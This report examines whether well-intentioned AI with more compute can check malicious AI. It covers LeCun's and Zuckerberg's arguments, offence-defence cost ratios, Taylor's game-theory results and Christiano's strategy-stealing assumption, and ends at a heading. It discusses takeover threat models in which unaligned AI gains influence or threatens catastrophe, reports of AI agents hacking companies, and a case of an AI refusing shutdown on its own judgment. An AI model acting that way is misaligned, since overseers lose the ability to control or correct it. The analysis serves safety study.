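# Can well-intentioned AI systems with more resources keep malicious AI in check?

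## The claim and what it assumes

People can use AI to attack and to defend. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software for a thief can find the same flaw for the bank. Some prominent figures in the AI industry conclude that well-intentioned people and institutions will keep malicious AI in check, because they will run more AI systems, on more computing power, than criminals, terrorists or runaway AI can.

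This argument depends largely on computing power, or compute. A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file still needs specialised chips to run it. Someone with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies, or let each copy work far longer on a hard problem. If an attacker and a defender have the same file, the one with more chips gets more work out of it.

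The claim affects who should have access to powerful AI. If well-intentioned systems with more resources can keep malicious users in check, developers can safely release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. If not, releasing these models gives malicious users a dangerous tool that the developer can't take back.

In this report, "benevolent AI" means AI that serves lawful, non-destructive ends, whether because of its own aims or those of the people directing it. "Malicious AI" means AI that works towards serious harm.

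### LeCun's AI police

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, gave an early version of the argument in a 2019 Facebook thread. A reader archived the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy problem. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though nobody programmed the robot to seek power.

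LeCun answered with a list of safeguards. The last was a second machine built solely to neutralise the evil one. He said this second machine "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. He therefore relied on specialisation rather than greater resources, but gave no evidence that specialised machines always win.

Zador added "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell found that "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, took Russell to mean that the protectors would also carry weapons and could have the same misaligned values. LeCun replied that defensive AI would resemble the police, not the military, and would have jurisdiction only over AI systems, never over humans. That does not explain why the defensive AI would stay within its jurisdiction, which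 was Bengio's worry.

Another item on LeCun's list is in tension with the rest. He wrote that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. But if something with little intelligence and few resources can defeat a much stronger opponent, the defenders' strength doesn't guarantee their success either.

By his January 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun had come to see a lead in progress as the deciding advantage. He argued that open publication would speed up research so that "the bad guys always trail behind", and then "it's my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter systems taking down the bad ones as police or armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would remove. LeCun replied that police in the United States hold the legal monopoly but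 many citizens own powerful weapons anyway, and he called those weapons a much bigger danger to life in North America than AI. His comparison therefore supports a modest reading of "in check", in which the state survives but the harm continues. Whether that is good enough depends on the most harm a single attacker can do.

LeCun also has a political reason for preferring this remedy to secrecy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. He has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs. He had not become more worried by October 2026, when Forlini (2026) reported his views in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he attributes recent incidents with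 rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, meaning test environments that developers had failed to seal.

### Zuckerberg's two essays

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tied the argument to compute in a July 2024 essay defending the release of Meta's newest Llama models with open weights. As TIME reported, he distinguished unintentional harm, which outside scrutiny of open models should reduce, from deliberate misuse. Against misuse, he argued that as long as models of a similar generation are open to all, states and large organisations can use their greater computing power to "check bad actors with less compute". This condition makes the two sides' models equal, so the outcome depends on compute. Zuckerberg also doubted that secrecy would give defenders better models, since most technology companies could not stop China from stealing theirs.

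LeCun's model for this was content moderation on social networks, where Meta runs large AI systems against abusers who have smaller ones. In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that Facebook's systems automatically detected about 25% of hate speech five years before, and that they took down 95% automatically in the year before the interview. That is a large gain, but content moderation unusually favors the defender, because Meta can inspect and delete any post on its own platform, and most posts that slip through do limited harm. Nobody can inspect what strangers run on their own machines in the same way, and a 5% failure rate would be alarming if what got through were a pathogen.

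Zuckerberg had wavered on openness, saying in July 2025 that Meta had to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Fortune, 2025). On 10 August 2026 he published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which makes "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He argues that police and armies have more weapons and better intelligence than the criminals they face, and that with AI, defenders will likewise have more compute "to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models", and sometimes better models. He then turns this forecast into a requirement, writing that society ensures that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources".

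Some of Zuckerberg's proposals are meant to bring that about. Developers would commit engineers to hardening critical infrastructure. They would also give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model, so that it could repair weaknesses before the public got the finished one. This would create lead time, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers lack. He was less sure about biological weapons, noting how few precedents there are. There he relied mainly on controlling physical materials and approving treatments faster, more than on giving defenders more compute, and he said the strategy should change if harmful examples began to appear.

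In the essay's best-known example, Zuckerberg argued that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about computer security, saying that one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, every system would become more secure. The court argument doesn't transfer easily to hacking, because a court brings both parties before a judge whose ruling binds them, while an attacker chooses the target and the moment and can skip everyone who has prepared.

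### Three versions of the claim

Proponents move between three claims that need different things to be true.

The claim about numbers is that most AI systems will be benevolent. LeCun relied on it when he told TIME that society as a whole could be trusted to use technology in an overwhelmingly positive way. The claim proves little on its own, because a million well-behaved assistants drafting letters do nothing to stop an attack.

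The claim about resources is that benevolent actors will hold a resource majority, meaning most of the resources that matter, above all compute. Zuckerberg argues this in his 2024 essay and in the passage on misuse in his 2026 essay. Benevolent actors can hold this majority even if malicious systems are numerous, provided those systems are small.

The claim about distribution is that many parties with capable AI will check one another. Most of the 2026 essay depends on this claim. Zuckerberg wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents aligned to their own goals, and he wants there to be several laboratories whose models have different values. This version assumes less about human nature, because rivals can restrain each other even if none of them is good.

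The claims about resources and distribution are in tension, and Zuckerberg uses both. Policing requires the police to be much stronger than anyone they might have to arrest, while mutual checking requires that nobody be too strong to check. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) argues that handing out models widely does not spread power if a few companies keep the machines, and cites an estimate that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute. That figure is reassuring to someone who trusts those companies to defend the public.

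### Misuse and misalignment

Malicious AI can arise in two ways. In misuse, a person directs a system towards harm. In misalignment, the system pursues harmful aims that nobody intended to give it. LeCun offered one remedy for both when he spoke of AI that behaves badly "either by bad design or deliberately". Zuckerberg treated them in separate parts of his 2026 essay, with superior resources as the answer to misuse and many competing agents as the answer to misalignment. (He discussed AI that improves itself as a further problem.)

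The difference matters when counting resources. A terrorist has whatever chips the terrorist can buy, rent or steal. A misaligned system may already be running in a respectable company's data centre, on compute that everyone had counted as benevolent. Suppose benevolent actors seem to hold 100 units of compute and malicious ones 1. If 5 of the 100 units are running misaligned systems, the true ratio is 95 to 6, or about 16 to 1. Misalignment in part of the majority reduces its advantage by much more than that part's share of the compute, because the lost units also strengthen the other side.

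Zuckerberg argues that this should not happen, because people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust. If billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, he reasons, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Wide use would be some evidence of that, since users abandon agents with faults they can see. It would be weaker evidence about faults that appear only in rare situations or when nobody is looking.

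### What an attack costs and what stopping it costs

Neither man put a price on defence. Scholars of war have long treated that price as central and call it the offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as a ratio: the forces an attacker requires to take territory, set against the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For AI it is handier to turn the ratio over and ask how much a defender must spend to cancel one unit of an attacker's spending, in a given domain and at a given time. Call that number *k*. If defenders have resources *D* and attackers *A*, the defence can hold only if

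*D* ≥ *k* × *A*

Suppose defenders have $100 million, 100 times as much as a hostile group with $1 million. The group mounts ten attacks at $100,000 each.

- If stopping an attack costs $1 million, *k* is 10. The defenders stop all ten and have $90 million left.
- If stopping an attack costs $10 million, *k* is 100. The ten attacks use up the entire $100 million, and the advantage is gone.
- If stopping an attack costs $100 million, *k* is 1,000. The defenders stop one attack and nine get through.

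The well-intentioned side therefore needs more than *k* times the malicious side's resources, not just more resources, and *k* differs enormously from one kind of attack to another. A software patch is a shared defence, which keeps *k* low because a patch developed once protects every user who installs it. In a weakest-link defence, the attacker can succeed by hitting any one of many targets, so the defenders have to guard them all and *k* can be very high. The value of *k* can also change. In the models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, the balance shifts as both sides invest more.

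### The five assumptions

In its resource version the claim rests on five assumptions, and the first critics went for several of them at once.

1. Benevolence: the majority is what it seems. Do the large actors, and the AI systems they run, really serve non-destructive ends? Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME in 2024 that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably turn models like Llama to repression. His colleague Anthony Aguirre attacked from the side of misalignment. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported his reply to the second essay: AI models, Meta's among them, had recently hacked other companies, so why did Meta think that anyone could control something far more capable? Those incidents are evidence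 of poor control over present systems. How much they reveal about much stronger ones is a matter of extrapolation.

2. Share: benevolent actors hold more. Who has the compute, and how much can a malicious actor get hold of unnoticed? In December 2023, as Business Insider reported, LeCun argued that terrorists who wanted to exploit open-source AI would need 2,000 graphics processors "somewhere that nobody can detect", as well as money and talent. That would be a serious obstacle to a group building or heavily reworking a model. It is less of one to a group that downloads a finished model and only has to run it.

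3. Conversion: more compute gives more defensive ability. Does the thousandth copy of a model find flaws that the first hundred missed, and can chips make up for missing laboratories, staff or legal powers? Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that any strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence has an equally effective counterpart open to a similarly sized group of humans, is a more exact relative of this idea.

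4. Cost: attack is not so cheap that it cancels the advantage. How large is *k* in each domain? Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that offence has to get lucky only once and defence every time, and that a virus can kill within days while deploying a treatment can take years. This has most force where one success is a catastrophe. It has much less against fraud or vandalism, where an attacker has to succeed again and again to do comparable damage.

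5. Use: defenders may act, and do so in time and wherever needed. Will the law, the owners of vulnerable systems and the makers of AI tools let them? When the model-hosting company Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on itself, closed commercial tools treated its logs as potentially malicious and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*. Place matters as well as time. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, warned that AI-powered attacks threaten countries with young institutions and little money far more than they threaten Silicon Valley. A majority of the world's compute does not protect a hospital to which nobody has assigned any of it.

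The assumptions can partly substitute for one another. A larger share of resources makes up for a defence that needs more of them, and a good shared defence can work without a majority. But extra compute cannot help defenders who are forbidden to act, and if the majority's own systems are misaligned, adding to them makes matters worse.

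## Game theory: how much influence a majority can secure

Even if benevolent actors hold most of the resources, it is unclear how much of the outcome they can secure against a minority that plays as well as it can. Jessica Taylor answered this question for a simple kind of contest, and Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends her answer to the real world.

### Taylor's theorem

Taylor studied what she called unit-sum games. Each of *n* players chooses an action and then receives a share of a single prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The shares may also depend on *X*, an unknown fact about the world, such as where a valuable resource lies. The game is symmetric if the players' identities don't matter, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is the rule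 it uses to choose them, which can involve chance.

The players are symmetric, meaning they all have the same options with the same effects, so a coalition of 99 players out of 100 represents a side with 99% of the resources.

Taylor proved in her Theorem 2 that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the shares in expectation (on average over all the dice rolls) if it has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the other coalitions' policies. This holds whatever *X* turns out to be. The *k* here is unrelated to the *k* that measures the cost of defence.

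The proof is short. Take one majority coalition and one minority coalition.

1. The majority divides itself into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the minority. Any leftover players do as they like.
2. Each group picks its actions using the minority's own policy, rolling its dice separately from the other groups.
3. There are now *k* groups of equal size following the same policy, counting the minority itself. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share.
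4. The shares add up to 1, so each of these *k* groups can expect at most 1/*k*. The minority therefore gets at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets the rest.

With 1,000 players, 10 of them hostile, *k* is 100. The other 990 form 99 groups of ten, and each group copies the hostile ten. That makes 100 identical groups, each expecting 1% of the prize, so the 99 non-hostile groups together expect 99%.

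This works even if the hostile ten know something that nobody else does. If they learn that the prize lies in the north and head there, the 99 copies head north too, without needing to know why. Taylor was looking for this property because AI systems with good values might start out with worse guesses about the world than their rivals.

The groups that make up the majority don't have to coordinate with each other either, but each group of ten must coordinate internally as effectively as the hostile ten do. Taylor pointed out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large coalition shouldn't count on keeping secrets. Copying doesn't require the whole majority to keep a shared secret.

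In some games a majority can get much more than its proportional share. Taylor's Theorem 1 uses a game in which everyone picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and the players who picked the most popular number split the prize. If 51 players out of 100 agree on a random number, their number always wins. Each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it, so the majority expects at least 99.9% of the prize. The majority must keep the number secret, because any outsider who learned it could pick it too. Taylor concluded that a minority has no general strategy that guarantees it a meaningful share.

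Taylor also saw a problem with copying outside the model. The best way to gain resources depends on where a group is and what it has. If a hostile group seizes the port next to it, a group in the desert can't do the same. An "action" therefore has to mean something more abstract, a policy for turning a group's own circumstances into a plan for gaining resources. She left open how anyone would work out a rival's policy in that form.

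### How two players beat three

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong followed up Taylor's result with games in which a majority is bound to lose. In the simplest version, which a commenter suggested to him, five players each pick red or blue. Those who picked the less common colour win. Every loser pays 1, and the winners split the money equally.

Two of the five form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The remaining three lose even if they confer and see the pair's choices before making their own.

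- If all three choose blue, four blue players pay 1 each. The only red player, who belongs to the pair, collects 4. The three lose 3 in total.
- If two choose blue and one chooses red, three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players collect 1.5 each. The three pay 2 and collect 1.5, so they lose 0.5 in total.

Swapping the colours changes nothing, so a loss of 0.5 is the best the three can do.

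This is consistent with Taylor's theorem. To turn the payments into shares of a prize, add 1 to each player's result and divide by 5. The three then hold (3 − 0.5)/5, or 50%. The theorem guarantees a coalition 50% once it has half the players, and nothing more until it has two thirds. The three make up 60% of the players, so they get exactly their guaranteed share. Armstrong generalised the game to more players and more colours, and in every case the majority gets exactly Taylor's minimum, so nobody can improve on her guarantee without assuming more about the game.

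Two of the three players can draw level with the pair by copying it and splitting between red and blue, but the third has no partner and loses either way. In a seven-player version, a majority of four beats a minority of three because four players divide into two pairs.

Members of the majority also have a reason to break away. If any two of the three keep their winnings to themselves, the pair gains 0.5 and the third loses 1. The two do better this way than by sharing the combined loss of all three.

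The effect is tiny when the majority is very large. If 97 players face 3, the 97 form 32 groups of three with one player left over, and the minority can expect at most 1/33 of the prize, about 3.03% instead of 3%. Armstrong's result therefore matters mainly for narrow majorities. It does little to weaken Zuckerberg's view, in which defenders have many times the attackers' resources.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

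Taylor's games are symmetric by definition, but real contests may not be. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) considered a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. For Taylor's argument to apply there, he wrote, whatever strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources must have an analogous strategy to "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which he required because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

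The name comes from an older argument about board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it, without having to watch and imitate the opponent. Christiano explained in the comments that he imagined a well-aligned AI using whatever procedure an unaligned AI would have used to find its plan.

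This matters for a reader's objection about two gunfighters. If one shoots first, the other can't save himself by copying him a moment later. The assumption requires only that either could have shot first, so the story does not refute it. The reader also gave a version that is harder to answer, in which a hostile group with 1% of the resources hides, and those who control the other 99% don't know they are in a conflict.

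Christiano thought the assumption plausible partly because he expected the long-run outcome to depend mostly on how much weight each party's preferences have. He argued that human decisions can hardly change which outcomes are physically possible, because that depends on facts about distant stars, and that settling space a few decades sooner makes little difference over such long periods. That leaves the weights and extinction as the main things people can affect.

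His other reason was that preferences gain influence mostly when the people or systems who hold them gain resources, and strategies for gaining resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one would, and the only difference is who receives it. Working with people who share one's values can also be copied, but only by a side whose values are at least as common as its rival's, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Other strategies are harder to copy, such as using obscure parliamentary procedures that favour one set of values over another. Christiano conceded that he had no clean argument for the assumption and treated it as a plausible default.

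### Where a minority has the advantage

He then listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Eight are relevant to malicious AI, while three have little to do with it: values changing over generations, institutions pursuing their own agendas, and simulated worlds.

Christiano considered alignment the most important issue. If people can build very capable AI but can't control its goals, then building it is a good plan only for someone who shares those goals. In his example, if smart AIs inevitably want to fill the universe with paperclips, building one helps only people who love paperclips.

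In cases of misuse, the effect of this failure depends on the attacker's goal. A criminal who wants an AI to steal money needs it to obey, so unreliable AI is a problem for the thief as well as the bank. Unreliability matters less to someone who wants only destruction, because an AI that goes wrong may still do damage.

Humans are also fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and its human opponents can't make the same threat. Christiano noted that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. Either side could therefore be more vulnerable. But AI systems that serve humans have to protect both people and machines, while a system that doesn't care about people only has to protect the machines.

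Persuasion creates a similar weakness. If an AI is built to do whatever its user wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what the user wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano doubted that they would accept such limits. He thought it more important that some ideas may be easier to persuade people of than others. If people can be talked into a simple ideology more easily than into a subtle one, those who hold the simple ideology can gain influence in a way that others can't copy. He credited this point to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment.

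Coordination could favour the minority too. Several unaligned AIs might have goals that are easy to write down, and could agree on an exact compromise between them. Humans have vaguer goals and would need political institutions to manage whatever they gained together. Taylor's majority doesn't have to act as one, but each of its groups has to be as well organised as the minority. Christiano worried that humans might be unable to form 99 such groups. He didn't expect this to be a large problem, because people can already cooperate tolerably well to gain influence they can use later.

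### Threats and recklessness

Some strategies are unavailable to anyone who cares whether the world survives. Christiano imagined a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The 99% can't usefully make the same threat, because they would lose far more by carrying it out. He had no firm view on how serious this problem was, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

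A small game from a later debate about the assumption illustrates the problem. A cautious side and a reckless side compete, and both can lose. The cautious side values its own victory at 3, the other side's victory at 2 and ruin at 0. The reckless side values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each side in turn can pass, surrender or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If both pass, a coin toss decides the winner.

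Suppose the cautious side moves first. If it passes, the reckless side would get 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button and 1.5 from the coin toss, so the reckless side would press. Passing is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the cautious side. The cautious side would get 1.8 from pressing the button itself and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. The reckless side wins without pressing the button, even though both sides had the same button and the same chances.

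Moving second doesn't protect the cautious side. If the reckless side passed, the cautious side would also pass, because it values the coin toss at 2.5. The reckless side would then get only 1.5, so it presses at once, which creates a 40% chance of ruin for both.

Even without making threats, someone who doesn't mind a risk of extinction can gain an advantage by using productive technologies that others consider too dangerous. Christiano thought this a fairly minor problem, because causing extinction on purpose seemed much easier than causing it by accident. He wrote that fewer people would try to cause it on purpose, but not so few that accidents would be the greater danger.

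Dai replied that in that case, the list should have had a separate entry for people who want to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, and that it might be worth treating separately. His original list had focused on rivals who want to control the future and left this advantage out. It applies to many of the people that critics of open-weight models worry about, who don't want to control anything.

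### How much of its wealth each side spends

The last item on the list is the easiest to apply to present-day defence. People want many things besides influence over the future. Christiano supposed that AI with 1% of the resources uses all of them to gain influence, while humans use only a tenth of their 99% for that purpose. The AI then has 1 unit against the humans' 9.9, and could end up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

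The same correction applies to any count of defenders' resources. In the condition *D* ≥ *k* × *A*, where *k* is again the amount of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack, *D* can include only what defenders devote to defence. A company with a thousand times a criminal's computing power may use almost all of it to answer customers' questions. If it devotes 1% to security and the criminal uses everything for attacks, its advantage is only 10 to 1.

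A difference in what two sides want can matter even if they start out equal. In another model from the later debate, two sides each own half of one territory and compete for a second territory of the same size. They pay for the contest out of the first territory and divide the second in proportion to what each spends. If both value everything they keep, each spends half of what it has, and they split the second territory evenly.

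If one side instead cares only about expansion, it spends all it has. The other side's best reply is to spend about 41% of its holdings, and the expansionist side takes roughly 71% of the second territory. It gets the larger share because it places no value on what it gives up, not because it has better technology or a larger army.

Christiano believed that caring more about the long run would give only a one-time advantage, and that a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. He also expected most short-term wants to be compatible with defence. Dai found this "too glib", because even a single loss might deprive humanity of much of what the future could hold. Christiano answered that he did worry about people misusing the opportunities AI gave them, especially by handing their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

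### Wei Dai's objection

Dai's main objection was that an AI that defers to its users will lose to one that plans decades ahead without asking permission. Christiano wanted to build corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. It would serve its users' short-term preferences, including their preference for staying in control. But users make mistakes and may fail to see which resources will matter in twenty years, and a corrigible AI would defer to them anyway.

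He compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman machine. The human player may know that the machine is gaining better positions, but that knowledge is useless unless the player hands every move to their own AI, whose only aim is to win.

Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the resulting company and its profits, rather than an instruction such as "start a car company". A user could ask an AI to gain influence that the user could direct later. If the user understood that other AIs were gathering more useful resources, a good assistant would recognise that the user wanted it to gather those resources too, without the user having to choose each one.

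Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" in two senses. The preferences seemed narrow, like fixing a particular bug, when Christiano argued that his systems would be safe, but seemed to cover open-ended plans for gaining power when he argued that they would be competitive. Christiano answered that he meant what users would want on reflection, and that his narrower examples described steps in training, not the finished AI.

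Dai pointed out that, under this answer, an AI that acts on what its user would want after reflection might refuse to shut down when the user presses the button, if it concludes that the user would, on reflection, prefer it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people might want to enforce obedience anyway, as a precaution. But that brings back some of the handicap Dai had described.

The handicap matters more for some jobs than for others. A hospital can tell an AI to find and repair flaws in its software without giving up control over anything else, and checking a repair is often easier than devising one. In an open-ended struggle for power, where even the goals of the next move are hard to explain, each request for approval is a bigger disadvantage. Dai's objection is therefore much stronger against hoping to contain a superhuman rival than against hoping to outspend ordinary hackers.

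Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but that it is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail. One reader who recommended the post for a collection of the year's best writing thought the post's own list of possible failures showed the assumption to be mostly false. The disagreement is partly about what the assumption is for. It has been useful for finding problems to work on, since each failure identifies an advantage that defenders would have to remove. But the forecast that 99% of the resources will secure 99% of the future depends on every one of those advantages staying small.

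### What a proportional share is worth

Even if the assumption were exactly true, it would not show that a majority can keep malicious AI in check. In Taylor's games, the shares always add up to 1, so players can compete for the prize but cannot destroy any of it. The games therefore leave out attackers who want to cause destruction rather than win a larger share, such as a terrorist who releases a pathogen.

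Some defenders of the assumption argue that once alignment is solved, the world will be close to a unit-sum game, at least for those who care mainly about resources over the very long run. Their reason is that there is a great deal of space to divide, and most ways of competing for it might waste only a small part. They admit exceptions, such as a physical process that could destroy everything once anyone started it. This argument may be right about rivals dividing up galaxies, but it offers little reassurance about someone who wants to black out a city next year.

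A small share of resources can also be enough for a catastrophic attack. Suppose such an attack costs $10 million, and a malicious group has $1 billion while everyone else has $99 billion. Even if the group is held to its proportional 1%, it can pay for the attack a hundred times over. The danger to victims depends on whether the group can afford an attack, which can't be determined from its share of resources alone.

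A high average share can also hide a risk of total loss. Imagine a game in which 100 players guess a hidden number and the closest guess takes the whole prize. If 99 players copy the hundredth player's way of guessing, their combined expected share is 99%, as Taylor proved, but in each game they have a 99% chance of winning everything and a 1% chance of winning nothing. If they play once a year and a single loss is final, their chance of surviving 69 years is only about 50%. The average is a sensible measure when losses are limited and winners can compensate losers, but not when the loss is extinction.

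In reply to some of this, Christiano wrote that a large coalition of humans can "simply stop a minority from doing something bad" instead of copying the minority and taking a proportional share. Police, for example, stop burglars by arresting them. In Taylor's number game, a majority can sometimes take nearly everything, and the same might be true of a majority that can find malicious systems and shut them down.

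Zuckerberg's version of the claim also depends on this, since he expects larger actors to check smaller ones, not just outgrow them. But the theorem about copying doesn't support it. Taylor assumes the majority knows the minority's policy, while real defenders may not know that the minority exists. And in a weakest-link defence, 99 well-equipped groups guarding 99 places can't stop an attack on a hundredth place that nobody is guarding.

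## Models of attack and defence: how large an advantage defenders need

Economists who study conflict often model an attack as a raffle. Both sides buy tickets, and the attacker's chance of winning equals the attacker's share of the tickets. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, the attack succeeds with probability

*A* / (*A* + *D*)

If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, an attacker who spends 1 against a defender who spends 100 succeeds about 1% of the time. Zuckerberg's argument works well in this model because the defender uses its whole budget against the attacker's whole budget.

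### One target or a hundred

In an example of weakest-link defence, the defender has to protect 100 hospitals with separate computer systems and spends 1 unit on each. The attacker spends 1 unit on a single hospital. The two sides have spent the same amount there, so the attack succeeds half the time, even though the defender outspends the attacker 100 to 1 overall.

If all 100 hospitals run the same software, the defender can put the whole 100 into finding and fixing its flaws. This shared defence gives every hospital the benefit of the full amount, so the attacker's chance falls back to 1%. But any flaw the defender misses is now present in every hospital. If one success lets the attacker into all 100, the expected loss is about one hospital, compared with half a hospital when the systems were separate.

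In the raffle, the defender must spend 99 times as much as the attacker on a shared defence to hold the attacker's chance to 1%. With separate systems, the defender must spend 99 times as much on each hospital, or 9,900 times as much in total. In the condition *D* ≥ *k* × *A*, *k* is therefore 99 for a shared defence and 9,900 for separate systems. Halving the acceptable risk roughly doubles both figures.

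These numbers depend on the raffle formula, which is a convenient assumption. A common variant raises each side's spending to some power before comparing the two. If the power is 2, an attacker outspent a hundredfold at a single target has a 0.01% chance of winning, rather than 1%. But an attacker who matches the defender's spending at one hospital out of 100 still wins there half the time, whatever the power.

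### When both sides choose what to spend

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a game in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker has to win only one. Economists call the defender's side of this game "weakest link" and the attacker's side "best shot". Both sides decide how much to spend. With many fronts, the defender can expect to gain nothing, even if it has an advantage at each front, and it sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

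In the model that Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) solve in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, a defender with *n* fronts always puts up a defence only if it values keeping all of them at least *n* − 1 times as much as the attacker values breaking through one. With 100 fronts, that is 99 times as much. At exactly that ratio, the defender outspends the attacker 99 to 1 on every front, but the attacker still breaks through somewhere 63% of the time. The defender's successes are then worth only just enough to cover its spending.

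The attacker's best plan in this game is to attack every front, because the first small sum spent on a front raises the chance of winning there by more than the next small sum does. If the attacker in the hospital example divides its budget among all 100 hospitals, its chance of at least one success rises from 50% to 63%.

Kovenock and colleagues tested the theory on 96 university students, who played attackers and defenders of four targets. In one version, a complete defence was worth 200 tokens to the defender and a breach was worth 40 to the attacker. The theory predicted that the defender would spend five times as much as the attacker and still lose a target 52% of the time. Contrary to the theory, when the raffle formula decided each target, attackers concentrated on a single target almost 45% of the time and attacked all four less than 30% of the time. Both sides also spent too much.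 But as the theory predicted, when a breach became worth 80 tokens, attackers spent more, defenders spent less and attackers won more often.

An attacker who can choose the timing does even better by trying the fronts one after another, according to *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012). The attacker can then stop committing resources as soon as one attempt succeeds.

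### When one loss is enough

The phrase "weakest link" goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer's example of an island whose inhabitants each build part of the dike around it. Whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) applied the idea to terrorism. It quotes the IRA's statement after the group bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton but failed to kill her: "We only have to be lucky once." In the paper's model, the attacker's strength relative to the defender's is multiplied by the number of targets.

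One argument is that governments face a weakest-link problem partly because voters may treat a single successful attack as a failure of the whole policy. Whether a defence has a weakest link therefore depends on what counts as a defeat for the defender.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine advantages for each side. Two of the defenders' advantages are that they outnumber attackers and that attackers have to get through all of a target's defences. If a hospital has three layers of defence and each independently stops 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through.

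### A thousand attempts

A failure rate of one in 1,000 attempts may still be too high. If defenders stop each attempt with probability 0.999, and the attempts are independent, their chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore about 63%, and it rises to more than 99% after 5,000 attempts.

More layers can make up for this. With six of the same layers instead of three, one attempt in a million gets through, and the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is only 0.1%. But this works only if the layers fail independently. If the same AI model runs all six checks, a trick that fools one may fool them all.

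The speed of detection matters even more in the model from *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), where small changes in the defenders' relative speed have an exponential effect on how many attacks they can withstand. For example, suppose an intruder has to pass ten defences, and at each one must get through before the defender notices. If the two are equally fast, the intruder passes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with about once in 59,000 if the defender is twice as fast. Defenders can also slow the intruder down, for instance by limiting how fast anyone can transfer data or by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

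Repetition gives an attacker a big advantage only if full-strength attempts take few resources. In the raffle, an attacker who splits 1 unit of resources into 1,000 tiny attempts against a shared defence of 100 units still has a total chance of only about 1%, because each attempt is so weak. The danger is that AI lets attackers make full-strength attempts with almost no resources. Defenders can learn from each failed attempt or arrest the attacker, so later attempts are not independent of earlier ones.

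### Bostrom's vulnerable world

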